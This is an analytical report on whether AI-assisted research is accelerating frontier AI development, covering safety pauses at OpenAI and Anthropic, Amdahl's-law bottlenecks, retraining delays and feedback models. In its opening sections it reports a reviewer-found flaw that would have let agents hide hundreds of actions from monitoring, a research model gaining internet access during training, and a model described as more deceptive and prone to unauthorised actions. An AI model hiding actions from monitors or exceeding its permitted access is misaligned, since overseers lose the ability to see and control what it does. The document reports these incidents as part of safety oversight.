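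Outside reviewers still find problems that a company's own checks miss. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

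### When safety work held up development

In the second half of 2026, safety concerns delayed training itself as well as releases.

| Developer | What it held back | When | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After the Hugging Face incident in July | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until August 28 | More than two weeks |
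| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Mostly resumed by August 31 | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | September 20 to October 1 | 11 days |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | From November to January | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's September pause came after a research model gained limited internet access during training. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The September pause and the two-week pause after the Hugging Face incident together took up 25 of the 73 days between July 20 and October 1, though other research continued during the earlier pause.

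The September pause interrupted the self-improvement loop in two places, because OpenAI stopped both training its most capable models and using them internally. Researchers could still work with less capable models, but they went without the most capable ones for 11 days.

On September 28, OpenAI said it would also hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks but did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and avoiding unauthorised actions. This is a good reason to repeat all the safety tests after further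 training, even when that training was meant to improve something else.

Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra seven weeks earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra may be a corrected version of the shelved model or the product of a longer training effort. If it replaced the shelved model, customers waited two to seven weeks longer than planned. OpenAI's researchers may have lost less time, because they may have been able to use the shelved model internally.

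By November 30, Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal deployment of one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It moved its next pretraining run to January to improve safeguards and may delay it further. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continues, which should make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

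### Shortening the delay or keeping it on purpose

A company that waits alone can fall behind its competitors. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities got ahead of its ability to control them, but dropped the promise in February 2026. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI also says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. If that pressure continues, laboratories will probably use faster tests to release models sooner, and may skip tests they can't speed up.

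Others want to protect or even extend the time for testing. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that pacing AI development means giving laboratories "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than imposing a fixed delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reports her view, notes that nothing guarantees the laboratories will take that time.

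*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model before using it to develop more capable ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Amodei would also require risk assessments before each new training run and before internal use.

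The 14 days start when training ends, so they can overlap with safety tests. If staff must wait two weeks for those tests anyway, the rule adds no delay. It would also achieve less if staff could use early checkpoints for AI research before training ended, as OpenAI's team did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer plainly inadequate. He imagines that once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude are needed to reach extremely dangerous capabilities. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add at most 84 days.

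The effect could be even smaller. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) adds the waiting periods to the AI Futures Project's forecasting model of AI progress. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The wait applies to every new AI model, but the total delay was only two to three times a single wait because research continues in the meantime with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. The delay would be longer if each new model were a much larger improvement on the one before. The exact figures also depend on the forecasting model's other assumptions.

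OpenAI prefers thresholds to fixed periods. A laboratory could move past a certain level of capability only after showing that its safeguards are sufficient, however long that takes. To set the levels, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower one.

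A laboratory can measure perplexity quickly on any checkpoint, so it could learn before pretraining ends that a model is approaching a threshold, and prepare the slower tests. But perplexity mainly tracks progress in pretraining. A better scaffold doesn't change it, and reinforcement learning can make a model better at research without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A limit based on perplexity alone would miss much of the progress from the fast loops.

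## What Amdahl's law says about a cycle with slow stages

AI agents can speed up some stages of the cycle, such as writing code and running small experiments, far more than they can speed up training or safety testing. Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole cycle. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors, but it applies to any process whose stages follow one another. If a share $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process speeds up by

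$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

However large $s$ becomes, the speed-up can't exceed $1/(1-p)$.

Take an invented cycle of 180 days, with 90 days of research, 60 of training and 30 of testing.

| Change | Research | Training | Testing | Whole cycle | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 60 days | 30 days | 180 days | 1 |
| Research 10 times faster | 9 | 60 | 30 | 99 | 1.8 |
| Research infinitely fast | 0 | 60 | 30 | 90 | 2 |
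| Research 10 times faster, training and testing 3 times faster | 9 | 20 | 10 | 39 | 4.6 |

Research is half of the original cycle, so speeding up research alone can at most double the overall pace. Once research takes nine days, speeding it up further can save at most nine days, while cutting training by a third saves 20 days. A laboratory with very fast research therefore gains most by shortening the slow stages.

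Anthropic applies the same reasoning to itself. Human code review is one bottleneck, and another is that staff working with Claude now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. If AI systems took over all of AI development, Anthropic expects that the pace would depend on how much computation was available or how quickly those systems found better ways to use it.

### Personal productivity and company speed

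Amdahl's law helps explain how researchers can become many times more productive while their company speeds up much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an example. As The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports, employees using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI. But Anthropic's models were improving only about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025.

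If both figures were accurate and comparable, the formula would imply that AI had sped up about 52% of the work. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half as large a gain. If the share of work sped up stayed at 52%, doubling the personal gain from sixfold to twelvefold would raise the company's speed only from 1.76 to 1.9 times the old rate.

The figures aren't directly comparable, though, because staff estimated their gain relative to having no AI at all, while the 1.9 is relative to a period when Anthropic already used some. METR treats the staff polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the true personal gain were fourfold, the accelerated share would be 63%.

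### Overlapping cycles

Amdahl's law describes one cycle from start to finish, but a laboratory can work on several models at once. Suppose the research team, the training chips and the testers each handle one project at a time. The time between new models then equals the length of the longest stage. Research is the longest at 90 days, so a new model appears every 90 days even though each takes 180 days to finish. If research becomes ten times faster, training becomes the longest stage at 60 days, so a new model appears every 60 days and each takes 99 days to finish.

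The laboratory could further shorten the time between new models by training two at once. But unless it gets more chips, each run would have only half as many, so each would take longer or produce a weaker model.

For a model to help with the next one from the start, it must be finished before the next cycle begins. Only two 180-day cycles can follow one another in 360 days, even if the laboratory overlaps cycles to finish a model every 90 or 30 days. Shortening the cycle to 99 days allows 3.6 in the same period, and shortening it to 39 days allows 9.2.

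A developer can finish training successive models roughly one to two months apart. METR's assessment lists three unreleased Anthropic models whose training finished in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Those dates don't show when work on each model began.

### Doing different work

The formula assumes that the amount of work in each stage stays the same. A laboratory whose research becomes ten times faster could instead keep the 90-day research stage and do ten times as much research in it. The cycle would still take 180 days, but each model would improve more. This is the better choice if the extra research makes the improvement more than 1.8 times as large.

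If the improvement grows with the square root of the amount of research, ten times as much research makes it 3.2 times as large. That is more than the doubling that infinitely fast research would bring if the amount of research stayed fixed. If the improvement grows only with the tenth root, the extra research adds just 26%, and the laboratory gains more by finishing the original amount of research early. Whether two is really the limit therefore depends on how quickly useful ideas run out.

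A laboratory can also move work out of the slow stages. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, expect that if long training runs held up progress, developers would rely more on scaffolds, prompts and short fine-tuning runs. That would work only while those methods kept producing large enough gains, and so far the gains from scaffolds have mostly been modest compared with those from new models.

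The slow stage can also get shorter. In an example from Eth and Davidson, if training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still put ten times as much effective computation into the model. The 60 days of training in the table would fall to 20. Eth and Davidson estimate that training efficiency doubles about every six months, so a 30-fold gain would take about two and a half years. If it doubled every month, the same gain would take five months.

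Eth and Davidson argue that if runs keep getting shorter, training will delay rapid acceleration but not prevent it. Testing could still limit the acceleration. If research and training took no time but testing still took 30 days, the cycle would be at most six times as fast as the original.

### Fast loops inside a slow one

Suppose a new model arrives every six months and doubles performance. Between models, a fast loop such as scaffold search reaches its maximum gain of 30% within days. The fast loop's long-run effect depends on how much of that gain carries over to the next model.

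One possibility is that the next model absorbs it. The new model is no better than it would have been if the scaffold had never existed. The fast loop then starts again and adds 30% to the new model. After $n$ new models, performance is

$$1.3\times 2^n.$$

The other possibility is that the gain carries over. The new model doubles the performance that the old model had reached with its scaffold, and the fast loop adds another 30% on top. Performance is then

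$$1.3^{\,n+1}\times 2^n.$$

| Time | New models alone | Scaffold gain absorbed | Scaffold gain carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 year | 4 | 5.2 | 8.8 |
| 2 years | 16 | 21 | 59 |
| 3 years | 64 | 83 | 402 |

If each new model absorbs the scaffold's gain, performance grows fourfold a year, as it would without the fast loop, and the scaffold only keeps the system about 2.3 months ahead. If the gain carries over to the next model, performance grows 6.8-fold a year and doubles every 4.4 months instead of every six. In both cases, speeding up the fast loop makes little difference, because it soon reaches its 30% gain and can't add more until the next model arrives.

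Eth and Davidson say that gains from scaffolds and fine-tuning multiply with gains from better training. They multiply in both columns, so multiplying alone isn't enough for faster growth. The scaffold's own contribution also has to grow, from a factor of 1.3 with the first model to 1.69 with the second and so on. Yu and colleagues' experiments with four Gemini models support this only weakly, since continuing from earlier scaffold work didn't always beat a new search.

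The fast loop may also shorten the slow one. If a scaffold made research 30% faster, the research stage of the 180-day cycle would take 69 days and the whole cycle 159. New models would arrive about 12% sooner, even if each one already had the scaffold's other benefits built in.

### Training runs and laboratory experiments

A biologist who wants to know how a drug affects growing cells has to wait for them to grow. Human cells in a dish typically divide about once a day. A thousand more dishes would let the biologist run more experiments, but the cells would not divide any faster.

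Training has a similar limit. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that more computation lets researchers run more experiments in parallel, but each experiment still has calculations that must wait for earlier ones. He compares this to a robot factory, where no number of engineers could double productivity in ten minutes because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times.

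But a developer has choices that the biologist lacks. Leaving aside the limits on parallel training, the effective computation that goes into a model is

$$E = e\,R\,T,$$

where $e$ is the efficiency of the training method, $R$ is the number of operations per second on all the chips together, and $T$ is the length of the run. With twice the efficiency or twice the chips, the developer can reach the same $E$ in half the time. The developer can also accept a smaller $E$ and train a weaker model sooner. Stopping a cell culture halfway doesn't give the same result on a smaller scale, since the cells simply haven't grown yet.

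Biologists can save time by using a faster-growing organism such as yeast, or by measuring an early sign of the effect. They then have to check whether the result holds in people, much as an AI developer has to check whether a small training run predicts a large one.

Some experiments are much harder to shorten. *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence*, an opinion column in News India Times, gives the example of cancer research, where living systems can take years to respond. Greater intelligence may help researchers choose better experiments, but they still have to wait for the results. Anthropic similarly notes that intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

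Developers choose how long a training run lasts, whereas a cell culture takes a natural length of time to grow. Eth and Davidson describe the length of a run as a compromise between finishing early, the price of computation and other considerations, and they expect faster progress to favour much shorter runs. Researchers still have to wait for a run in progress, but future runs don't have to take as long.

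### Lambert's case for slower progress

Training time is only part of the sceptical case. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI models are becoming central to AI development, but expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect because friction will offset much of what the models add.

One source of friction is that agents do best with a single measure to improve, such as a model's error on test text, while building a leading model means making many methods work together and improving many abilities without damaging others. Lambert says the last 1 to 3% of performance accounts for over 90% of the difficulty of good post-training. He also doubts that lower error always makes a model more useful, or that progress on narrow tasks will make models much better at designing their own successors.

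More agents also bring diminishing returns. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and people have to supervise the agents. Lambert thinks that a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, that some people can get more out of 30 or 40, and that few could come up with 300 or 400 tasks a day. Amdahl's law gives a similar pattern. Suppose agents can share 90% of a project equally, while the other 10% can't be divided. Four agents would finish 3.1 times as fast as one, 40 would finish 8.2 times as fast, and 400 only 9.8 times.

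Lambert also expects people to keep deciding how companies divide their computation, because he thinks AI systems are unlikely to get billions of dollars' worth to use entirely on their own. He considers this a smaller obstacle. If AI-run experiments quickly produced useful results, companies would have a strong reason to allow more of them.

Naam finds in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents can solve many problems faster, but that the gains often shrink very quickly on harder problems. He adds that there is little experimental data and that the returns may change.

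Trammell agrees that there is a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once, but he argues that better tools can raise it. AI agents can share code, experiment logs and even identical weights, so they may be much easier to coordinate than people. But copies of one model also share its biases, and a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a problem such as making NanoGPT training more efficient, and measuring the group size at which adding agents stops helping. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools raise the limit.

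Another reply is that AI systems may take over the slow human tasks. Steve Newman had used Amdahl's law to criticise *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI eventually makes AI research hundreds or thousands of times faster. He argued that tasks AI couldn't speed up would limit the overall speedup. Newman (2025), in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, withdraws much of that objection, because the forecast's "superhuman AI researcher" must by definition beat people at every research task, including whichever one would otherwise be the bottleneck. But he adds that such a system may take longer to build. In that case, the hardest tasks would delay the start of very fast progress instead of limiting it later.

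METR's findings don't settle the dispute. According to Infobae, METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computation or data that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but isn't confident in this conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the findings as a sign that there are no clear bottlenecks, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of them.

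The near-doubling of Anthropic's pace is evidence against progress at a constant rate, but it is as consistent with a one-time speed-up of half the work as with the start of a longer acceleration. The index behind the estimate also covers tasks that are easy to check, where Lambert expects agents to do well.

### Computation for experiments

Newman still doubts that very large speed-ups are possible if the supply of computation, human data and experts stays roughly fixed. Computation is a particular problem because most new ideas need testing on chips, and more thinking doesn't make the chips faster. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) asks whether thinking and computation are complements, meaning that more of one is of limited use without more of the other. A simple formula for complements is

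$$Y=\frac{1}{0.5/K+0.5/L},$$

where $Y$ is the speed of research, $K$ is the computation for experiments and $L$ is the amount of skilled thinking, all set to 1 at the start. If $L$ rises tenfold while $K$ stays the same, research becomes 1.8 times as fast. Unlimited thinking only doubles it. These are the same figures as in the 180-day example, although here thinking and computation work together instead of in sequence.

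If thinking could replace computation more easily, the limit might disappear. With $Y=\sqrt{KL}$, for example, a hundred times as much thinking would make research ten times as fast, and adding more would keep speeding it up.

Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find several ways to do more with the same chips. Better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs. AI researchers could also catch errors before an experiment starts, choose more informative experiments, and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. Small runs can sometimes replace large ones, as when OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth as much computation.

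Even so, fixed hardware matters to Eth and Davidson's estimates. Before allowing for it, they estimate that each doubling of all past research effort produces one to four doublings in the capacity of AI software. Allowing for it lowers the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 doublings. In their model, fully automated research speeds up if this figure is above one and slows down if it is below one, so the adjustment makes the outcome much less certain.

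In a reply to Newman, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that much better judgement and flawless execution could make a fixed amount of computation more than 100 times as useful. He reasons that the median employee at an AI company probably uses computation a tenth as effectively as the best one, and that AI could surpass the best by an even wider margin. The estimate extrapolates far beyond any human researcher, so it shows at most that such a gain is possible.

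Another reply to Newman uses the example of an imaginary company with only 300 mediocre researchers, who think and write code 100 times more slowly than normal. With the same chips as OpenAI, it would clearly make much slower progress, so perhaps much faster and better researchers would make much faster progress. But speeding up one stage changes the length of the cycle less than slowing it down by the same factor. In the 180-day example, making research 100 times slower makes the cycle about 50 times as long, while making it 100 times faster cuts the cycle roughly in half. The argument therefore works only if better researchers also find ways to shorten the other stages or do more with each experiment.

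More efficient algorithms also help experiments less when the tests have to grow with the leading models. Even if algorithms become ten times as efficient, a laboratory may still train its best model for as long as before on the same chips. A test at 10% of the full run's size then takes the same amount of computation as it did before.

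## How feedback delay limits acceleration

Even if AI systems did all of AI research, most improvements to training would take effect only when the next model was trained. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, estimates how much this would slow a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more chips. Acceleration would take about 20% longer according to one of its calculations, and two to three times as long according to the other.

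### Spending one doubling on shorter runs

The first calculation estimates how many times software efficiency must double before the pace of progress doubles, with fewer doublings meaning faster acceleration. Without retraining, Forethought estimates very roughly five doublings for fully automated research, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

When each turn of the loop includes retraining, a laboratory must first find better software and then train a model that uses it. The overall pace doubles only if both stages take half as long. Five doublings of efficiency halve the research time but don't shorten training, because a laboratory normally uses higher efficiency to train a better model in the same time. To halve the training time too, it uses a sixth doubling to train an equally good model with half the computation.

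Progress still accelerates with retraining, but it takes six doublings instead of five to double the pace. The extra doubling matters more when acceleration would otherwise be very fast. For example, if one doubling were enough without retraining, two would be needed with it.

This reasoning assumes that half the computation takes half the time. Limits on parallel training could prevent that for very short runs, and retraining could then slow progress much more. The reasoning also assumes that the two stages happen one after the other, although researchers can keep working while a model trains.

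Another difficulty is that some improvements work well only in large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case:

$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T,$$

where $C$ is capability, $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is the computation used for training. Once $A$ is larger than $T$, better algorithms add nothing. A laboratory that halved $T$ to finish sooner would get a quarter of the capability, and no new algorithm could make up the difference. Cunningham and colleagues add that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected to have more chips each year. With a fixed number of chips, they might look for methods that suit small runs.

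### When automation comes before short runs

The second calculation compares two spreadsheet models. In both, AI takes over all AI research when software efficiency is already doubling about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. In the version with retraining, the latest model has just finished a 100-day training run. The lab then uses half of that run's chips for research and the other half to keep training the model with the newest algorithms.

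The better algorithms take time to have much effect. By day 60, each operation adds four times as much to the model as at the start, but the model's total effective training is only 1.6 times the original amount. It reaches 2.5 times by day 100 and 13 times by day 200. These figures, from a table in the note, are only a rough guide because the note's text gives a 100-fold gain by day 200.

In the version without retraining, every improvement helps immediately. This is realistic for better prompts, better tools and more efficient inference, but not for new pretraining methods.

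If the pace doubles after every three doublings of efficiency, each doubling takes $2^{-1/3}$, or about 79%, as long as the one before. When the first takes 1.2 months, all the later ones together take only a few months more, however many there are:

$$\frac{1.2}{1-2^{-1/3}} \approx 5.8 \text{ months}.$$

The spreadsheet gives about 5 months. The 1.2-month figure is based on the AI researchers staying as good as they were on the first day, while in the spreadsheet they keep improving. Efficiency becomes infinite at the end of the 5 months, which can't happen, so progress would reach some other limit earlier.

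| Doublings of efficiency that double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 30 days | With retraining, first run 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 3 months | Not given | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the first calculation, retraining would raise the number of doublings from three to four, which would increase the total time by about 30%, from 5.8 months to 7.5. In the spreadsheets, the total rises from 5 months to 10 or 16.

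The results differ because the calculations start with training runs of different lengths. The first assumes that laboratories shorten their runs gradually as progress speeds up, so a 100-day run would have shrunk to about ten days by the time progress was ten times as fast. The second, in the spreadsheets, starts with progress already that fast but runs still long. The first is more realistic if automation comes gradually, and the second if it comes suddenly. Laboratories would have a reason to shorten their runs, since the $1/g$ rule favours runs of about six weeks when efficiency doubles every month.

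Even the slower version doesn't include retraining from scratch. Ege Erdil, who also worked on the latency limits of training, has made a version in which each model must be trained from scratch. Forethought mentions his version but gives no results for it.

Judging by the note's numbers, restarting would set training back at first. If a new run began on day 60 with the same half of the chips and algorithms four times as efficient, by day 100 it would have only 0.8 times as much training as the original model, compared with 2.5 times for the continually trained model. The new model would match the original on day 110. Later restarts would lose less, because by day 200 the original run makes up less than a tenth of the continually trained model's total training.

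Both retraining columns leave out gains a laboratory can make without retraining, such as more efficient ways of running a model and other improvements after pretraining. Forethought says that large gains of this kind could allow a very fast explosion even with long training runs. The true figure would then be closer to the column without retraining. However, the gains measured so far, at least for scaffolds, have mostly been too small to have that effect.

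### What a fixed delay changes

In Forethought's first calculation, the delay shrinks as progress speeds up. Burtsev's September 2026 model keeps it fixed in the main scenarios, which makes the delay's effect easier to isolate.

Burtsev considers a small extra improvement, such as a discovery that puts a laboratory slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The better system speeds up later research, but only after a delay. Meanwhile, the laboratory has used up some of the easier improvements, so further progress is harder. The size of the lead, $\xi$, changes according to

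$$\frac{d\xi}{dt} = -v\sigma\,\xi(t) + vg\,\xi(t-\tau).$$

Here $v$ is the current pace of progress, $\sigma$ measures how quickly further progress gets harder, $g$ is the strength of the feedback, and $\tau$ is the delay. $g$ already accounts for improvements that fail their tests or never reach the next system.

Whether the lead grows depends on

$$R = \frac{g}{\sigma}.$$

The lead grows if $g/\sigma$ is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The delay does not change this threshold. A constant lead is the same size now as it was one delay ago, however long the delay is, so the two terms cancel exactly when $g=\sigma$.

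The delay does affect how fast a lead grows once $R$ is above 1. If the lead grows as $e^{\lambda t}$, the equation becomes

$$\lambda + v\sigma = vg\,e^{-\lambda\tau}.$$

When research throughput is very high, $\lambda$ is tiny compared with $v\sigma$ and drops out. That leaves $e^{\lambda\tau}=R$, so the growth rate approaches

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln R}{\tau}.$$

With $R=2$ and a delay of six months, the growth rate is 1.39 per year, so the lead doubles every six months and grows fourfold in a year. With a delay of three months, the rate is 2.77 per year and the lead grows sixteenfold in a year. Halving the delay therefore has the same effect as raising $R$ from 2 to 4.

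The delay matters less at lower throughput. The table shows how many times larger the lead becomes in a year, based on the full equation with $R=2$. Throughput is given as $v\sigma$, the yearly rate at which the lead would fade without feedback.

| Throughput, $v\sigma$ | Six-month delay | Three-month delay | No delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 7.6 | 22,000 |
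| Unlimited | 4 | 16 | Unlimited |

A shorter feedback cycle does little for a laboratory with low throughput, but when throughput is high, only a shorter cycle or stronger feedback can help much. As in Amdahl's law, speeding up research helps less and less while the delay stays the same. Duplicated work may limit progress before the delay does. Trammell points out that if two teams do the same research, the second team's work is mostly worthless, so adding researchers may not raise throughput in proportion.

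With a fixed delay and a constant $R$, growth is exponential at most. It can become faster than exponential if each cycle is shorter than the last. For example, if the first cycle takes six months and each later one is 20% shorter, an unlimited number of cycles would fit into 30 months. But if testing takes at least a month per cycle, the cycles reach that minimum length after about 25 months. With $R=2$ and very high throughput, the lead would then double every month, which is extremely fast, but the growth rate would no longer rise.

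$R$ is also unlikely to stay constant. In Burtsev's main model, research gets harder as a system approaches the limit of the available methods, so $R$ eventually falls below 1. A new network design or scientific idea could raise that limit and start another period of acceleration.

Burtsev simulates several such paths. Artificial general intelligence arrives after 24 years and superintelligence after 96 without feedback, compared with 4.5 and 4.95 years with the strongest feedback. These results are illustrations rather than forecasts, since he chose the 24 years to fit expert surveys and says that no direct measurements constrain the strength of the feedback or how quickly research gets harder. His main scenarios all use the same half-year delay, so they don't show the effect of shortening it.

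In the fastest scenario, the step from general intelligence to superintelligence takes 0.45 years, less than one feedback delay. This can happen because the delay limits how soon new gains feed back into research, but improvements already in use can produce a lot of progress in the meantime.

### Estimating the strength of the feedback

To estimate whether the feedback is strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange their condition as a product of three quantities:

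$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot A,R}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}}\cdot\varepsilon_{R,C}\cdot\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

In this formula, $R$ stands for research effort, which combines people, AI agents and computation for experiments, and is unrelated to Burtsev's $R$.

The first quantity is the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% of extra research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1 because they assume that efficiency and effort have both been tripling every year. They take the last quantity, how strongly capabilities respond to efficiency, to be 6.5, so doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle quantity, the gain in research productivity from one more point on the index, must therefore exceed $1/6.5$, which gives the 15% threshold.

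For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

The paper estimates the actual gain at 9% per point by comparing two models. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made software engineers faster. Spread evenly over those 16 points, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff later reported is $4^{1/16}=1.09$, or 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

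Small changes to the inputs can reverse the conclusion. The paper cites another estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when all stages of training are included. With that figure and the other inputs unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But if AI only doubled productivity, the highest figure in a METR survey of technical workers, the gain per point would be about 4%. Two of the researchers, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

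Burtsev's threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is the same for every delay, which suggests that the closely related condition here can leave out delay and still show whether acceleration can sustain itself. But the condition can't show whether the acceleration would take months or decades. Delay also complicates the measurement, because staff can report a productivity gain within weeks of getting a new model, but the gain can't produce a better model until the next cycle ends.

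Passing the threshold once also wouldn't guarantee lasting acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of the training process until the parts it can't improve limit further progress. They cite METR's experiment with an agent on the NanoGPT speedrun as a sign of such diminishing returns. The agent found cheap improvements at first, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending.

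### Whether progress is already accelerating

The best score on Epoch AI's index rose linearly by 14 points a year between September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, and early September 2026. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. Other models have gained about 6 points a year. Reasoning models thus brought faster progress, but the pace hasn't clearly kept rising since.

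A steady rise on this index still represents exponential growth. With the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use, a rise of 14 points a year corresponds to an 8.6-fold annual increase in effective training computation. If training computation kept growing at its long-run rate of four- to fivefold a year, that alone would add about 9 or 10 points a year. Much of the steady rise may therefore come from more chips rather than from AI's help in research.

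A change would also be hard to see in the index at first. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they contribute about 7 points a year by the same slope. Doubling that contribution would add 3.5 points in six months, while the uncertainty interval around the score of a single model, OpenAI's o3, is about 3 points wide.

Anthropic made a similar assessment in early September. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the model's ability to speed up the company's AI research as "in line with current trends" and judges the model to be well below Anthropic's researchers and engineers in capability.

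METR later estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, which suggests a faster pace. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz notes that the estimate ranges up to about threefold, and he therefore disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 doesn't cross one of the autonomy thresholds in its safety policy. METR's figure is for a different internal model, but he considers the two models reasonably close in capability.

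METR's figure can be compared only roughly with the 15% threshold, because METR estimated the pace of progress, which also depends on how many chips and people a company has. If Anthropic's models gained 14 points over the year to October 2026, a 1.9-fold increase in research productivity would be about 5% per point and a threefold increase about 8%, both below the threshold.

By Forethought's measure, however, this would be fast acceleration. Algorithmic efficiency that grows three- to tenfold a year doubles about 1.6 to 3.3 times in that year. The pace at Anthropic would then have nearly doubled after fewer doublings of efficiency than the five Forethought expects under full automation. But Forethought assumes a fixed number of chips and AI that already does all the research. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that Anthropic's spending on computation is growing fourfold a year. AI also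 went from doing a small part of Anthropic's research to doing a large part of it, a change that can happen only once.

The same page summarises a test from November 17, 2026, in which Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models attempted real work tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met Epoch's standard for its employees. The best models therefore still could not reliably take over some of the work people did, and automating a larger share of research could speed progress up again.

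Another large increase in pace, while chips and staff kept growing at the same rate, would be stronger evidence of feedback. Such an increase would take time to appear. If a full cycle takes six months, the first models that Anthropic's October 2026 systems helped build from the start would be ready around April 2027.
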